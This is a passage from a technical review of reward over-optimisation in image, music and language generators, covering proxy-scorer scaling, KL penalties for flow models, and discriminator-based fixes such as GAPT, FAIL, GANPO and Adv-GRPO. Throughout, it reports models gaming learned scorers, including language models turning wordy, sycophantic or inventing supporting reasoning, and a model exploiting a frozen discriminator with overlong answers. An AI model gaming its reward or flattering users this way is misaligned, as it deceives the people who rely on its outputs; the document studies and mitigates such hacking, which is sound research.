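The gain is limited both by how far the policy can move and by the number of comparisons. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of one chosen without regard to quality can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average.

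The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p = 0.01$, then 100,000 comparisons support about 7.6 nats and a gain of up to $3.9\sigma$. A million comparisons support 9.9 nats and $4.5\sigma$, so ten times the data raises the maximum gain by about 14%. These numbers are unsuitable for setting a real budget because the model assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, whereas a scorer learns features that carry over between responses. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a stylised measure of that generalisation.

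The theory explains a plateau in the true score better than a decline. Its lower bound assumes an ideal proxy that gives the average quality implied by the data. The expected proxy score then equals the expected true score, so allowing more KL divergence when optimising the proxy brings no benefit but does no harm. A real scorer has to extrapolate, which can cause the decline.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gold score with an $R^2$ of 0.992 and $\log M$ with 0.990, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference was significant for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Faster growth fitted much worse, with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$, so returns diminish quickly.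 These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the advice on budgets only indirectly. The data also grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come from wider coverage as much as from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human choices or train a policy.

### What changes when the output is an image

Text is discrete, so it has no direct equivalent of the small, invisible pixel changes that raise an image's score. Kwa and colleagues had to search by swapping whole tokens, and they found very improbable strings with modest scores. An image optimiser can use the scorer's gradient at every pixel. The language results should therefore apply better to policy-gradient training of image generators than to DRaFT, ReFL or noise optimisation, which use that gradient.

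KL also means something different in each setting. A language model lists the probability of every possible next token, so comparing two models at each step is straightforward, as it would be for a music generator that produces tokens. The KL between two diffusion models' finished images has no such simple form. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* replaces it with an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise to a flow model's steps, which makes each step a Gaussian with a simple formula:

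$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,k_t^2\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\,\Delta t, \qquad k_t = \frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{1-t}{2t}\,\sigma_t.$$

Here $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the velocities of the trained and reference models, $\Delta t$ is the step length, and $\sigma_t$ is the added noise. Halfway through the process, at $t = 0.5$, reducing $\sigma_t$ from 0.7 to 0.35 nearly triples the KL for the same change in velocity. A KL limit of 7 nats that is safe for text therefore can't be carried over to images, and KL values from two image runs are comparable only if the runs use the same noise.

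Clipping, which caps the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one, also needs adapting. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that these ratios sit mostly below 1 in flow models, so successful steps rarely reach the upper limit. They trace this to the Gaussian formula, in which the average log ratio is negative. This average is negative for any two different distributions, including those over words, but in flow models its size and spread depend on the noise at each step. A single clipping range is therefore too loose for noisy steps and too tight for clean ones. Their method removes this negative offset and rescales the ratios. At a comparable proxy score, it kept a second, "gold" score stable, while the gold score under ordinary Flow-GRPO declined.

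Gao and colleagues' gold scorer produced the proxies' training labels, so it was right by definition. Image researchers usually check against human ratings or a held-out scorer trained on other people's choices. The held-out scorer is a weaker gold standard, because its score may fall either from exploitation or because the people whose choices trained the two scorers have different tastes. Human ratings avoid this problem, but they are usually too sparse to trace a curve.

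The reference also differs. Gao and colleagues' language models started from training on human demonstrations, so human writing influenced the result only through the reference model. Image researchers can also compare outputs with photographs directly. DDRL, a method in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, penalises the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over real data instead of generated outputs. This strongly discourages the generator from dropping a kind of image that the data contain, but only weakly discourages it from adding kinds that they don't. If 90% of the outputs matched the data perfectly and 10% were rubbish found nowhere in it, the penalty would be only $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ nats, while the usual reverse KL would be infinite.

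Over-optimisation looks different in text and images but often has the same origin. Language models become wordy and agree with the user even when the user is wrong, and Wang, Tian and colleagues also describe invented reasoning that makes an answer look well supported. Length and agreement in text, much like saturation and sharpness in images, went with approval in the training data and are easy to increase. Removing one of them may not be enough, since the model still over-optimised when Rafailov and colleagues penalised length. The symptoms in text can also be harder to notice, because spotting an invented argument can take expert knowledge, while anyone can see a duplicated limb in an image.

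### Which language findings hold for images

| Finding in language models | Evidence from these image studies |
|---|---|
| True preference peaks and then falls while the score rises | Tested, mostly with held-out scorers or AI judges |
| The gold score follows the fitted curves in $d$ | None |
| Larger scorers are harder to exploit | Some, mostly indirect |
| A KL penalty works like early stopping | Tested, with a different result |
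| Scorers' errors are probably light-tailed | None |
| Gains grow very slowly with the number of comparisons | None |

The hump is the best supported of these findings, and it also appears outside text and images. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot controller used an imperfect score to choose among candidate movements. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 50, that score kept rising while the accurate score fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) produced the same pattern for text with a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5% of responses. For images, Zhai and colleagues tested best-of-n only up to $n = 50$ (2.9 nats), and they reported how the Aesthetic Score grew with $n$ but not how much people liked the images. Best-of-n may well have a peak for images too, but these results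 can't show where it is.

*RewardDance* (2025) trained an image generator with scorers of 1 to 26 billion parameters. The larger scorers tended to give more varied scores during training, which the paper takes as a sign that the generator was exploiting them less. This is plausible, since a generator that relies on one trick would get similar scores every time, but scores can vary for other reasons. *SoliReward* (2025) found that video scorers became much more accurate from 1 to 8 billion parameters but improved little from 8 to 14 billion. The largest scorer also separated good from bad videos less clearly on unfamiliar material, possibly because it had too little training data. So a larger scorer probably helps only when there are enough comparisons to train it.

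The image evidence differs most from the language result on the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the object-placement tasks of GenEval and raised its accuracy from 63% to 95%. With a penalty of suitable strength, the model reached the same high reward as without one and kept its image quality, though training took longer. They say the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) also trained on GenEval and found that a KL penalty improved most other scores on general prompts.

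These results conflict with Gao and colleagues' less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL, while Liu and colleagues compared them at the same reward. In the language experiment, a penalised run reached any given proxy score at a lower KL. Past the peak, a lower KL meant a higher gold score, so the penalised run would also have looked better when compared at the same proxy score, though it wouldn't have beaten a run that stopped at the peak. On GenEval, stopping early means fewer correctly placed objects, which people want, so a penalty that allows longer training has an advantage. But GenEval's reward comes from rules and an object detector, so the result may not apply to a learned preference.

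When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward without a KL penalty, they saw no loss of image quality, but the images for each prompt became much less varied. Gao and colleagues' experiment couldn't have detected this, because the gold scorer scored each answer separately. A KL penalty can therefore be useful for images even when it doesn't improve the average score. However, in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), stronger penalties preserved more variety but reduced the gains in prompt-following and predicted preference. He and colleagues try to limit this reduction by penalising only images whose scores look unreliable.

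Some image scorers are partly protected against heavy tails because their scores are bounded. HPS, for example, is 100 times a cosine, so it can't exceed 100, which rules out the unlimited gains in Kwa and colleagues' proof. A bounded scorer can still be wrong by enough to matter, as the artefact tests on HPS showed.

The effect of dataset size could be measured on images much as Gao and colleagues measured it on text. HPSv3 could serve as the gold scorer and label image pairs for smaller proxies trained on 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons. The threshold might differ considerably from the 2,000 comparisons found for text, because a scorer built on CLIP has already learned a good deal about images.

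## Adding a discriminator's verdict to the reward

Correcting a scorer's errors takes new human choices, which are slow and expensive to collect. A discriminator can learn without them, because its training examples are reference data and whatever the generator has just produced. Researchers can therefore leave the scorer fixed, keep training a discriminator alongside the generator, and add its verdict to the reward:

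$$R(x) = S(x) + \lambda\,R_D(x).$$

Here $R_D$ increases with the discriminator's output $D(x)$. (Adv-GRPO, by contrast, retrains the scorer itself.)

### From a verdict to a density ratio

For one output $x$, the standard discriminator loss is

$$-p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) - p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

Raising $D$ lowers the first term and raises the second. The loss is smallest where the two effects cancel, at $p_{\text{data}}/D = p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$, which rearranges to

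$$\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the raw number, or logit, that the network computes before a sigmoid turns it into a probability.

If $R_D$ is this logarithm, its average over the generator's outputs is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$. The objective then has the same form as an ordinary KL penalty, with the reference data in place of the reference model, and the optimum is

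$$\pi^*(x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{S(x)/\lambda}.$$

If the reference data contain no six-fingered hands, the best generator never draws one, even if the original model often drew them and the scorer rates them highly.

Real discriminators only approximate this ratio. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) warns that it may not hold for networks trained with other losses. The reference and generated data also need to overlap. If they don't, the ideal discriminator outputs 1 for all reference data and 0 for all generated data, as *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows. The generator then can't learn which of its outputs are closest to the reference data, because they all get the same verdict.

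A common choice for policy-gradient training is $R_D = -\log(1-D)$, which for an ideal discriminator equals $\log(1+p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}})$. This reward is 2.30 at $D = 0.9$, 0.69 at $D = 0.5$, and 0 when the discriminator rejects the output outright. Because it can't go below 0, the penalty for an unrealistic output is limited. With $\lambda = 1$, a bizarre output loses only 0.69 by falling from $D = 0.5$ to $D = 0$, so a scorer that overrates it by one point more than makes up the loss. The log ratio would penalise such an output more heavily, since it falls without limit as $D$ approaches 0.

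### Noticing a loss of variety

Suppose the reference data contain four kinds of image in equal shares, and the generator starts with the same shares, so the discriminator outputs $D = 0.5$ for every image. The scorer slightly overrates kind A, and optimisation raises A's share to 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. A frozen discriminator still outputs 0.5 for every image, because each looks as real as before, so the realism term does not penalise the collapse.

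Retraining the discriminator on the current outputs lowers its verdict on A to $0.25/(0.25+0.97) \approx 0.20$ and raises its verdict on each of the other kinds to $0.25/(0.25+0.01) \approx 0.96$. With $R_D = -\log(1-D)$, the reward is 0.23 for an image of kind A and 3.26 for any other, so the generator gains about three points by making one of the other kinds instead of A. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the general rule that the generator's density is too high where the discriminator's output is small. The discriminator in the fashion study was frozen, which may be why diversity showed no clear change as the discriminator's penalty rose.

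The correction has to come before the other three kinds disappear completely, because after that every output earns the same 0.22 and a policy gradient has no difference in reward to reinforce. Ordinary GANs also lose variety, even though their discriminators never stop learning. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) attributes this to an objective that behaves like the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a generator only lightly for leaving out parts of the data.

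According to *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), in theory the discriminator should train to convergence between small generator updates. But a discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs can forget old faults. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The newest outputs contain only refusals, so the discriminator gets little training in rejecting invented facts, and the model may start inventing them again. To prevent this, they fill half of each discriminator batch with earlier outputs. In chat tests with AI judges, this improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points over training on new outputs alone.

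Training the discriminator on older generated images weakens the incentive to make neglected kinds of image when variety is collapsing. In the example with four kinds of image, if half of the generated images in the discriminator's training come from before the collapse, the advantage of making a neglected kind drops from about 3.0 points to 0.7. This happens because the older images make the generator look more varied than it now is.

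### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator as the only reward when training a small language model to write like GPT-5-Chat, whose answers served as the reference data. In one run, they trained the discriminator for two passes over the small model's outputs and then froze it. After around 300 steps, the small model was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, training was stable for thousands of steps. If GPT-5-Chat's answers tended to be longer than the small model's, the frozen discriminator would have learned to reward length. It would not have learned to penalise excessive length, because its training data contained no answers that were too long.

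*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It trained a model on arithmetic puzzles by following the gradient of a critic, a network that predicted success and was frozen like the discriminator. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's average prediction rose from about 3 logits, or a 95% chance of success, to over 80 logits, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Training the critic for longer before freezing it didn't help, but refitting it after every step kept its predictions in a sensible range.

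Refitting worked there because a program can check the puzzle answers. No program can check taste in the same way, but a discriminator gets correct labels without human annotation, because we always know whether the generator made an image. However, these labels don't measure whether an image is good. ArtifactReward scores artefacts directly, but its weights stay fixed, so long training might exploit it too.

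### Chords for a live melody

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes GAPT, a method for training a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time. The model has to choose each chord before it receives the melody note that will sound with it. A model that has only imitated existing songs does this badly, because finished songs don't show how to recover from a wrong guess. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise recovering from its own mistakes.

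The fixed scorers measure how well chords fit a melody. Some compare vectors that represent the melody and the chords, and others estimate the probability that the two belong together rather than being paired at random. They learned from songs, not people's choices, so a high score means musical fit, which is only part of what a player wants. When Wu and colleagues trained on these scorers without a discriminator, the chords fitted the melody but became simple and repetitive. The reward already penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid this by alternating between two chords.

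The KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse either. Its reference was a model that receives the whole melody in advance, because earlier work had failed to train a good accompanist with the imitation-trained live model as the reference. Wu and colleagues conclude that KL is insufficient in their setting, but they used a penalty strength of 0.001, and a heavier penalty might have preserved more variety.

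GAPT adds $-\log(1-D)$ to the coherence scores and rule penalties, all with equal weight. The discriminator receives only the chords. Its training has two phases:

1. For the first 200 updates of the chord model, train the discriminator after every fifth update.
2. From then on, average $R_D$ over the last three updates, and train the discriminator only if the average is above 1.0.

A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D \approx 0.63$, so in the second phase the discriminator trains only when the chord model is fooling it. This keeps it from becoming so accurate that every output gets almost no reward. Over 1,000 updates of the chord model, the discriminator trained 40 times in the first phase and 27 times in the second, when it was frozen about 97% of the time. A discriminator can therefore stay useful with very little training if that training is well timed.

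The table gives results for melodies from the test set and from Wikifonia, a collection that the chord models weren't trained on. Harmony is the fraction of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of chord sequences contains.

| System | Harmony, test | Diversity, test | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
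| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords (earlier system) | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The two GAPT rows differ only in the discriminator, which brings diversity most of the way back to that of the original songs. This gain is larger than the variation between runs. Over three training runs each, test diversity averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. The gain in harmony is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between GAPT runs. The Vendi Score isn't a fully independent measure of diversity, since it uses vectors from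 one of the scorers that guided the training.

Wu and colleagues also paired each system with a simulated melody player that responds to the chords. Removing the discriminator cut harmony from 0.648 to 0.540 and diversity from 12.9 to 5.7. But a melody player that adapts well can compensate for an accompanist that adapts poorly, and the imitation-only model scored highest on both measures here, at 0.650 and 18.1, although it had the lowest harmony in sessions with real musicians.

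Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered test harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without adding any diversity. This discriminator receives only the chords, so it can't detect when realistic chords ignore the melody. Giving it the melody as well also made results worse, with harmony at 0.467 and diversity at 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator then memorised melody-chord pairs from the training songs.

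The clearest failure came when the rule penalties were removed. The model began to produce invalid sequences, for example by breaking the required pattern of starting a chord and then holding it. No real song in the data breaks this pattern, so an ideal discriminator would have rejected every such sequence, yet training still produced them. Either the chord model fooled the discriminator or the coherence scores outweighed a rejection, since $-\log(1-D)$ limits how much a rejection can lower the reward. Restoring just the penalty for invalid output fixed the problem.

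### What twelve musicians thought

Wu and colleagues then asked 12 experienced musicians to play with three systems: the imitation-only model, ReaLchords and GAPT. The musicians didn't know which system they were playing with, and the order varied. With each system they played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They used five-point scales to rate how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted, and how much control they felt.

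GAPT had the highest average on all three. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) for speed of adaptation and control, but not for how well the harmony matched. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords", which is direct evidence that players notice and dislike the collapse.

It is weaker evidence for the discriminator itself, because ReaLchords also lacked GAPT's entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over several chords, and it trained on one song collection instead of three. The musicians never played with a version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator, so only the simulation isolates the discriminator's effect. The other differences seem minor in the simulation, where ReaLchords and GAPT without its discriminator had nearly the same diversity on the test set (21.0 and 20.8). Most of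 the extra variety the musicians heard probably came from the discriminator.

### HPSv3 with and without a discriminator

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on images in *FAIL*. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev using 13,000 images from a stronger Google generator, one for each prompt. These images, rather than photographs, formed the "real" class, so the discriminator rewarded resemblance to another model's output. They first trained FLUX to imitate the images with ordinary supervised training. One version of the method then passed the discriminator's gradient back into the generator, and another used $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward for a policy gradient.

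Each version was run with the discriminator alone, a frozen HPSv3 alone, and both. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well images follow the prompt, and UnifiedReward is a held-out scorer.

| Training | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.306 |
| Gradient: discriminator | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.394 |
| Gradient: HPSv3 | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.425 |
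| Gradient: both | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 | 3.483 |
| Policy gradient: discriminator | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 | 3.444 |
| Policy gradient: HPSv3 | 61.27 | 84.11 | 12.56 | 3.450 |
| Policy gradient: both | 64.27 | 84.70 | 11.75 | 3.453 |

With the policy gradient, adding the discriminator to HPSv3 lowers the HPSv3 score by 0.81 points and raises the UniGen-Bench score by three points, as a realism term should. With the direct gradient, adding it improves all four measures, including HPSv3. This is surprising, because a term that only limited how far the generator could optimise HPSv3 would be expected to lower that score.

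The improvement could come from better examples, from less exploitation, or from both. The discriminator brings in 13,000 images from a better generator, and learning from those raises HPSv3 even when HPSv3 isn't part of the reward. A run that combined HPSv3 with continued supervised training on the same images would help to separate the two effects.

The numbers are also weak evidence that HPSv3 alone did harm. Ma, Li and colleagues say that prompt-following degraded significantly in the direct-gradient run, but it was slightly higher than after supervised training, though lower than with the discriminator. Their sample images are more persuasive. They show oversaturated colours and unnatural fine texture under HPSv3 alone, and much less of both with the discriminator added. The researchers had no human ratings of the combined models.

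*FAIL* also compares a frozen discriminator with one that keeps learning. Its "RLHF" baseline trained a network of the same design to prefer the expert images to FLUX's outputs, then froze it and used it as the reward. Apart from a slightly different loss, this is a frozen discriminator. After 50 steps of direct-gradient training, its results were better than those of supervised training, with an HPSv3 score of 10.18. After 400 steps, the frozen network's reward had kept rising, but HPSv3 had dropped to 8.90, below where it started. Training with the discriminator that kept learning raised HPSv3 to 10.82 in the same number of steps. Updating that discriminator took only 0.8 of the 53 seconds in each training step.

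### Which discriminators are easier to fool

The discriminator in those runs was built on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Ma, Li and colleagues compared it with one built on DINOv3, which processes images but not text, and one built on FLUX.1 itself. They did not use an HPSv3 reward in this experiment.

| Discriminator built on | UniGen-Bench, gradient | HPSv3, gradient | UniGen-Bench, policy gradient | HPSv3, policy gradient |
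|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX.1 | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

DINOv3 did worst of the discriminators with the direct gradient. *FAIL* suggests this is because DINOv3 can't check an image against the prompt and because its gradients are easier to exploit. The policy-gradient results are evidence against the first reason, since DINOv3 did about as well as the other discriminators there, still without seeing the prompt. The second reason fits better, because a policy gradient can't easily find the small changes that fool a network.

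With FLUX.1 as the discriminator, imitation alone reached an HPSv3 score of 12.35, slightly higher than the 12.21 from maximising HPSv3 directly, and the images also matched the prompts better. With good enough reference images, imitation alone may provide much of the benefit of optimising a scorer.

Training can still collapse even if the discriminator keeps learning. The policy-gradient version improved quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, even though it also had a KL penalty. The direct-gradient version improved more slowly but was still improving at step 2,000. This is the opposite of what we would expect if direct-gradient methods were more prone to reward hacking, although a training collapse isn't necessarily exploitation. Ma, Li and colleagues found that a few outputs far from the reference model were dominating the updates. When they left out any output whose KL was more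 than two standard deviations above the batch average, the policy-gradient version trained for 800 steps without collapsing.

Without supervised training first, the direct-gradient version reached only 55.23 on UniGen-Bench after 800 steps, compared with 63.38 with it, although its HPSv3 score was slightly higher. The policy-gradient version could collapse within about 100 steps without that training. We would expect this from the problem of non-overlapping sets, since FLUX without supervised training is easy to tell apart from a much stronger generator.

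### A discriminator for a language model's internal states

In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a KL penalty on words is a poor measure of meaning. "Hi there" and "Hit there" are close as text but mean different things, whereas "Good morning to you" means much the same as "Hi there" but is far from it as text. Their method, GANPO, therefore compares the numbers in the language model's last layer as it processes an answer. The density of these numbers isn't known, so a KL penalty can't be computed for them, but a discriminator can estimate how much two sets of them differ.

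GANPO adds this penalty to DPO or to SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. At each step, the model in training and the reference model both process the same pair of preferred and rejected answers from a dataset. One discriminator handles the states for preferred answers and another handles those for rejected answers. The reference model's states count as "real" for both. To make training more stable, each discriminator compares a state's logit with the average logit of the opposing set.

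Adding a discriminator gave consistent but small gains. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the win rate adjusted for length rose from 27.8% to 29.7% for Gemma2-2B with DPO and from 32.3% to 33.9% for Llama-3-8B. With SimPO, the gains were 0.7 and 2.2 points. For Gemma2-2B, a fixed discriminator gave 27.0% and a small trainable one gave 27.5%, both slightly worse than no discriminator, so the discriminator had to be large enough to benefit from continued learning.

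GANPO's advantage over DPO grew when the models sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common and the text more erratic. Jiang and colleagues also compared the discriminator with an ordinary reward model on such text, using a larger reward model as the judge. The discriminator's correlation with the judge was 0.59 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.52 at 2.0, while the ordinary reward model's was 0.14 and −0.50. Much of the text at these temperatures is likely to be broken, and a discriminator should be good at detecting that. The result suggests that the two networks fail on different kinds of text, as they must for a realism term to help, but it doesn't show that the discriminator is better at judging between two well-written answers.

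GANPO is closer to a KL penalty than GAPT or *FAIL* is, because its standard is the reference model rather than human writing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can inherit the reference model's flaws. GANPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, never on text the model being trained has just written. If that model started giving everyone the same answer, GANPO's discriminators would have no examples of this to learn from.

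## Retraining the scorer while the generator exploits it

A separate discriminator leaves the scorer's errors in place and has to outweigh them. GRPO-Guard, GARDO, DDRL and ArtifactReward, all covered in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, don't change the preference scorer either. Researchers can instead retrain the scorer so that images exploiting its errors stop getting high scores. Retraining requires examples of good and bad outputs, but researchers can rarely collect new human choices during a training run. The methods in this section differ mainly in what they use in place of those choices.

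### Adv-GRPO

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, treat reference images as good and the generator's own images as bad. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) on PickScore much as Flow-GRPO does, with 16 generated images per prompt. It also has eight reference images per prompt, and uses them as follows:

1. Compare the average PickScore of the generated images with that of the references.
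2. As long as the references score higher, train only the generator.
3. If the generated images score higher, treat this as a sign of exploitation and train the last two layers of PickScore's vision branch to score references above generated images.
4. Go on training the generator with the altered scorer.

Step 3 uses the standard discriminator loss, with the scorer's output in place of $D$. The scorer's learning rate is 60 times smaller than the generator's.

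GRPO subtracts each group's average score from the score of every image in the group, so lowering all the generated images' scores by the same amount would have no effect on the generator. Suppose four images for one prompt score 22.0, 22.2, 22.4 and 23.0, and the last one is oversaturated. If retraining the scorer lowers each score by 0.5, training still favours the oversaturated image. If it lowers that image's score by 1.0 and the others by 0.2, the third image scores highest. Retraining has to lower the scores of exploited images more than the rest, which it will tend to do if oversaturation is what distinguishes generated images from references.

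The trigger in step 3 is crude. It misses exploitation that leaves the generated images' average score below the references'. It can also fire without exploitation, because existing scorers give low scores to many good reference images, as Mao and colleagues noticed. This fits the scoring paradox that Ba and colleagues reported. Retraining is still useful when the trigger fires for this reason, provided the references are better than the generated images. But if the generated images were better, retraining would teach the scorer to give them lower scores.

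The supplement to *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that generated images outscored the references throughout training. If this includes the PickScore run, the condition that triggers scorer updates was always met, so the scorer was trained continuously.

### What the raters preferred

Adv-GRPO reached an average PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82 and well above SD3's 21.70. Under PickScore's formula, a gap of 0.04 means people should choose Flow-GRPO's image over Adv-GRPO's about 51% of the time.

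Twelve expert raters disagreed. They compared pairs of images on 100 prompts per comparison and judged quality (including freedom from distortion), aesthetics and match to the prompt separately. Mao and colleagues report these win rates for their own models:

| Reward in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Criterion | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
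| Retrained PickScore | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text accuracy and likeness to references | Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text accuracy and likeness to references | SD3 | Match to prompt | 77.6% |
| DINO discriminator | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
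| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

The paper's introduction gives the 70.0% figure for aesthetics, but its abstract and results section give it for quality. The paper and its supplement also give different numbers of raters per pair, 12 in one and three in the other. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on 70% is at most about 9 points, so the preference is clear.

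Only the first two rows test a retrained preference scorer. The text-accuracy reward comes from a program that reads the words in an image, and the discriminator loss can't retrain that program. Mao and colleagues instead took a weighted average of text accuracy and the image's CLIP similarity to a reference. The 85.3% is therefore evidence for adding a fixed realism term, but it isn't evidence for or against retraining.

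Retraining also didn't remove PickScore's bias. Raters preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO's images to SD3's, but training on PickScore still lowered image quality below SD3's. Raters had found the same loss of quality in ordinary Flow-GRPO, although its developers saw none when they trained on PickScore. Adv-GRPO beat Flow-GRPO on quality with a 70.0% win rate, so retraining recovered part of the lost quality.

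Mao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which limited PickScore to 21.84, but they say the images looked worse. They say the penalty is hard to tune because a strong one blocks improvement and a weak one allows exploitation. A KL penalty worked better for Flow-GRPO's developers on a different task, so this result may depend on the penalty's strength and the length of the run.

### Replacing the scorer with a discriminator

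Because of the remaining bias, Mao and colleagues built a second version that uses DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 network in the *FAIL* experiments, instead of a preference scorer. They keep DINOv2 frozen and train a small classification head on top of it to distinguish reference images from generated ones.

The head outputs an unbounded number $h$. The loss is $\max(0, 1-h)$ for a reference image and $\max(0, 1+h)$ for a generated image, so a reference with $h = 0.4$ has a loss of 0.6 and one with $h = 1.3$ has a loss of zero. The head scores the whole image and a random selection of small patches, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. It takes ten training steps for each generator step, far more than the chord discriminator in GAPT.

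Raters preferred this version to SD3 on all three criteria. On quality, the DINO version beat the Flow-GRPO model in 93.5% of comparisons, and the retrained PickScore version beat the same model in 70.0%. If these votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, the DINO version would beat the retrained PickScore version about 86% of the time. By this estimate, removing the preference scorer improved quality more than retraining it did.

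The DINO version also raised accuracy at writing text from 0.59 to 0.69 and the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, although its reward doesn't take the prompt as input. This is probably because garbled letters and malformed objects look different from those in the references whatever the prompt. Training directly on text accuracy reached 0.91, so a general reward is a weak substitute when the goal is specific and easy to check.

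Mao and colleagues generated the reference images in these experiments with Qwen-Image, a more recent generator, rather than using photographs, so "realism" means likeness to Qwen-Image's output. A fault that Qwen-Image often has would count as realistic, and an image better than anything Qwen-Image makes could lose reward for being different. When they used anime pictures as references, SD3's images came to look like anime.

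Raters preferred the DINO version to supervised fine-tuning more than 70% of the time on both quality and aesthetics, so better examples don't explain the whole gain. With only 200 references, the generated images were as similar to the references (0.621) as with the full set, compared with 0.592 for SD3. But this similarity was also measured with DINO features, so it isn't independent of the reward. It also doesn't show whether training on 200 images narrows the range of images the generator makes.

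### What remains of the preference signal

Retraining could in principle erase everything PickScore learned about human preferences. If Adv-GRPO trained PickScore until the discriminator loss stopped falling, and the scorer were flexible enough, it would become an ideal discriminator, whose output depends only on how common each kind of image is among the references and the generated images.

With a separate discriminator, the objective $S+\lambda R_D$ keeps the original scorer at a known weight, whereas Adv-GRPO has no such weight. How much of the preference signal its scorer keeps depends on the trigger, the low learning rate and retraining only two layers, and their combined effect is hard to predict. Comparing the retrained scorer with the original on held-out pairs from Pick-a-Pic would be a simple check, but Mao and colleagues' tables don't include it.

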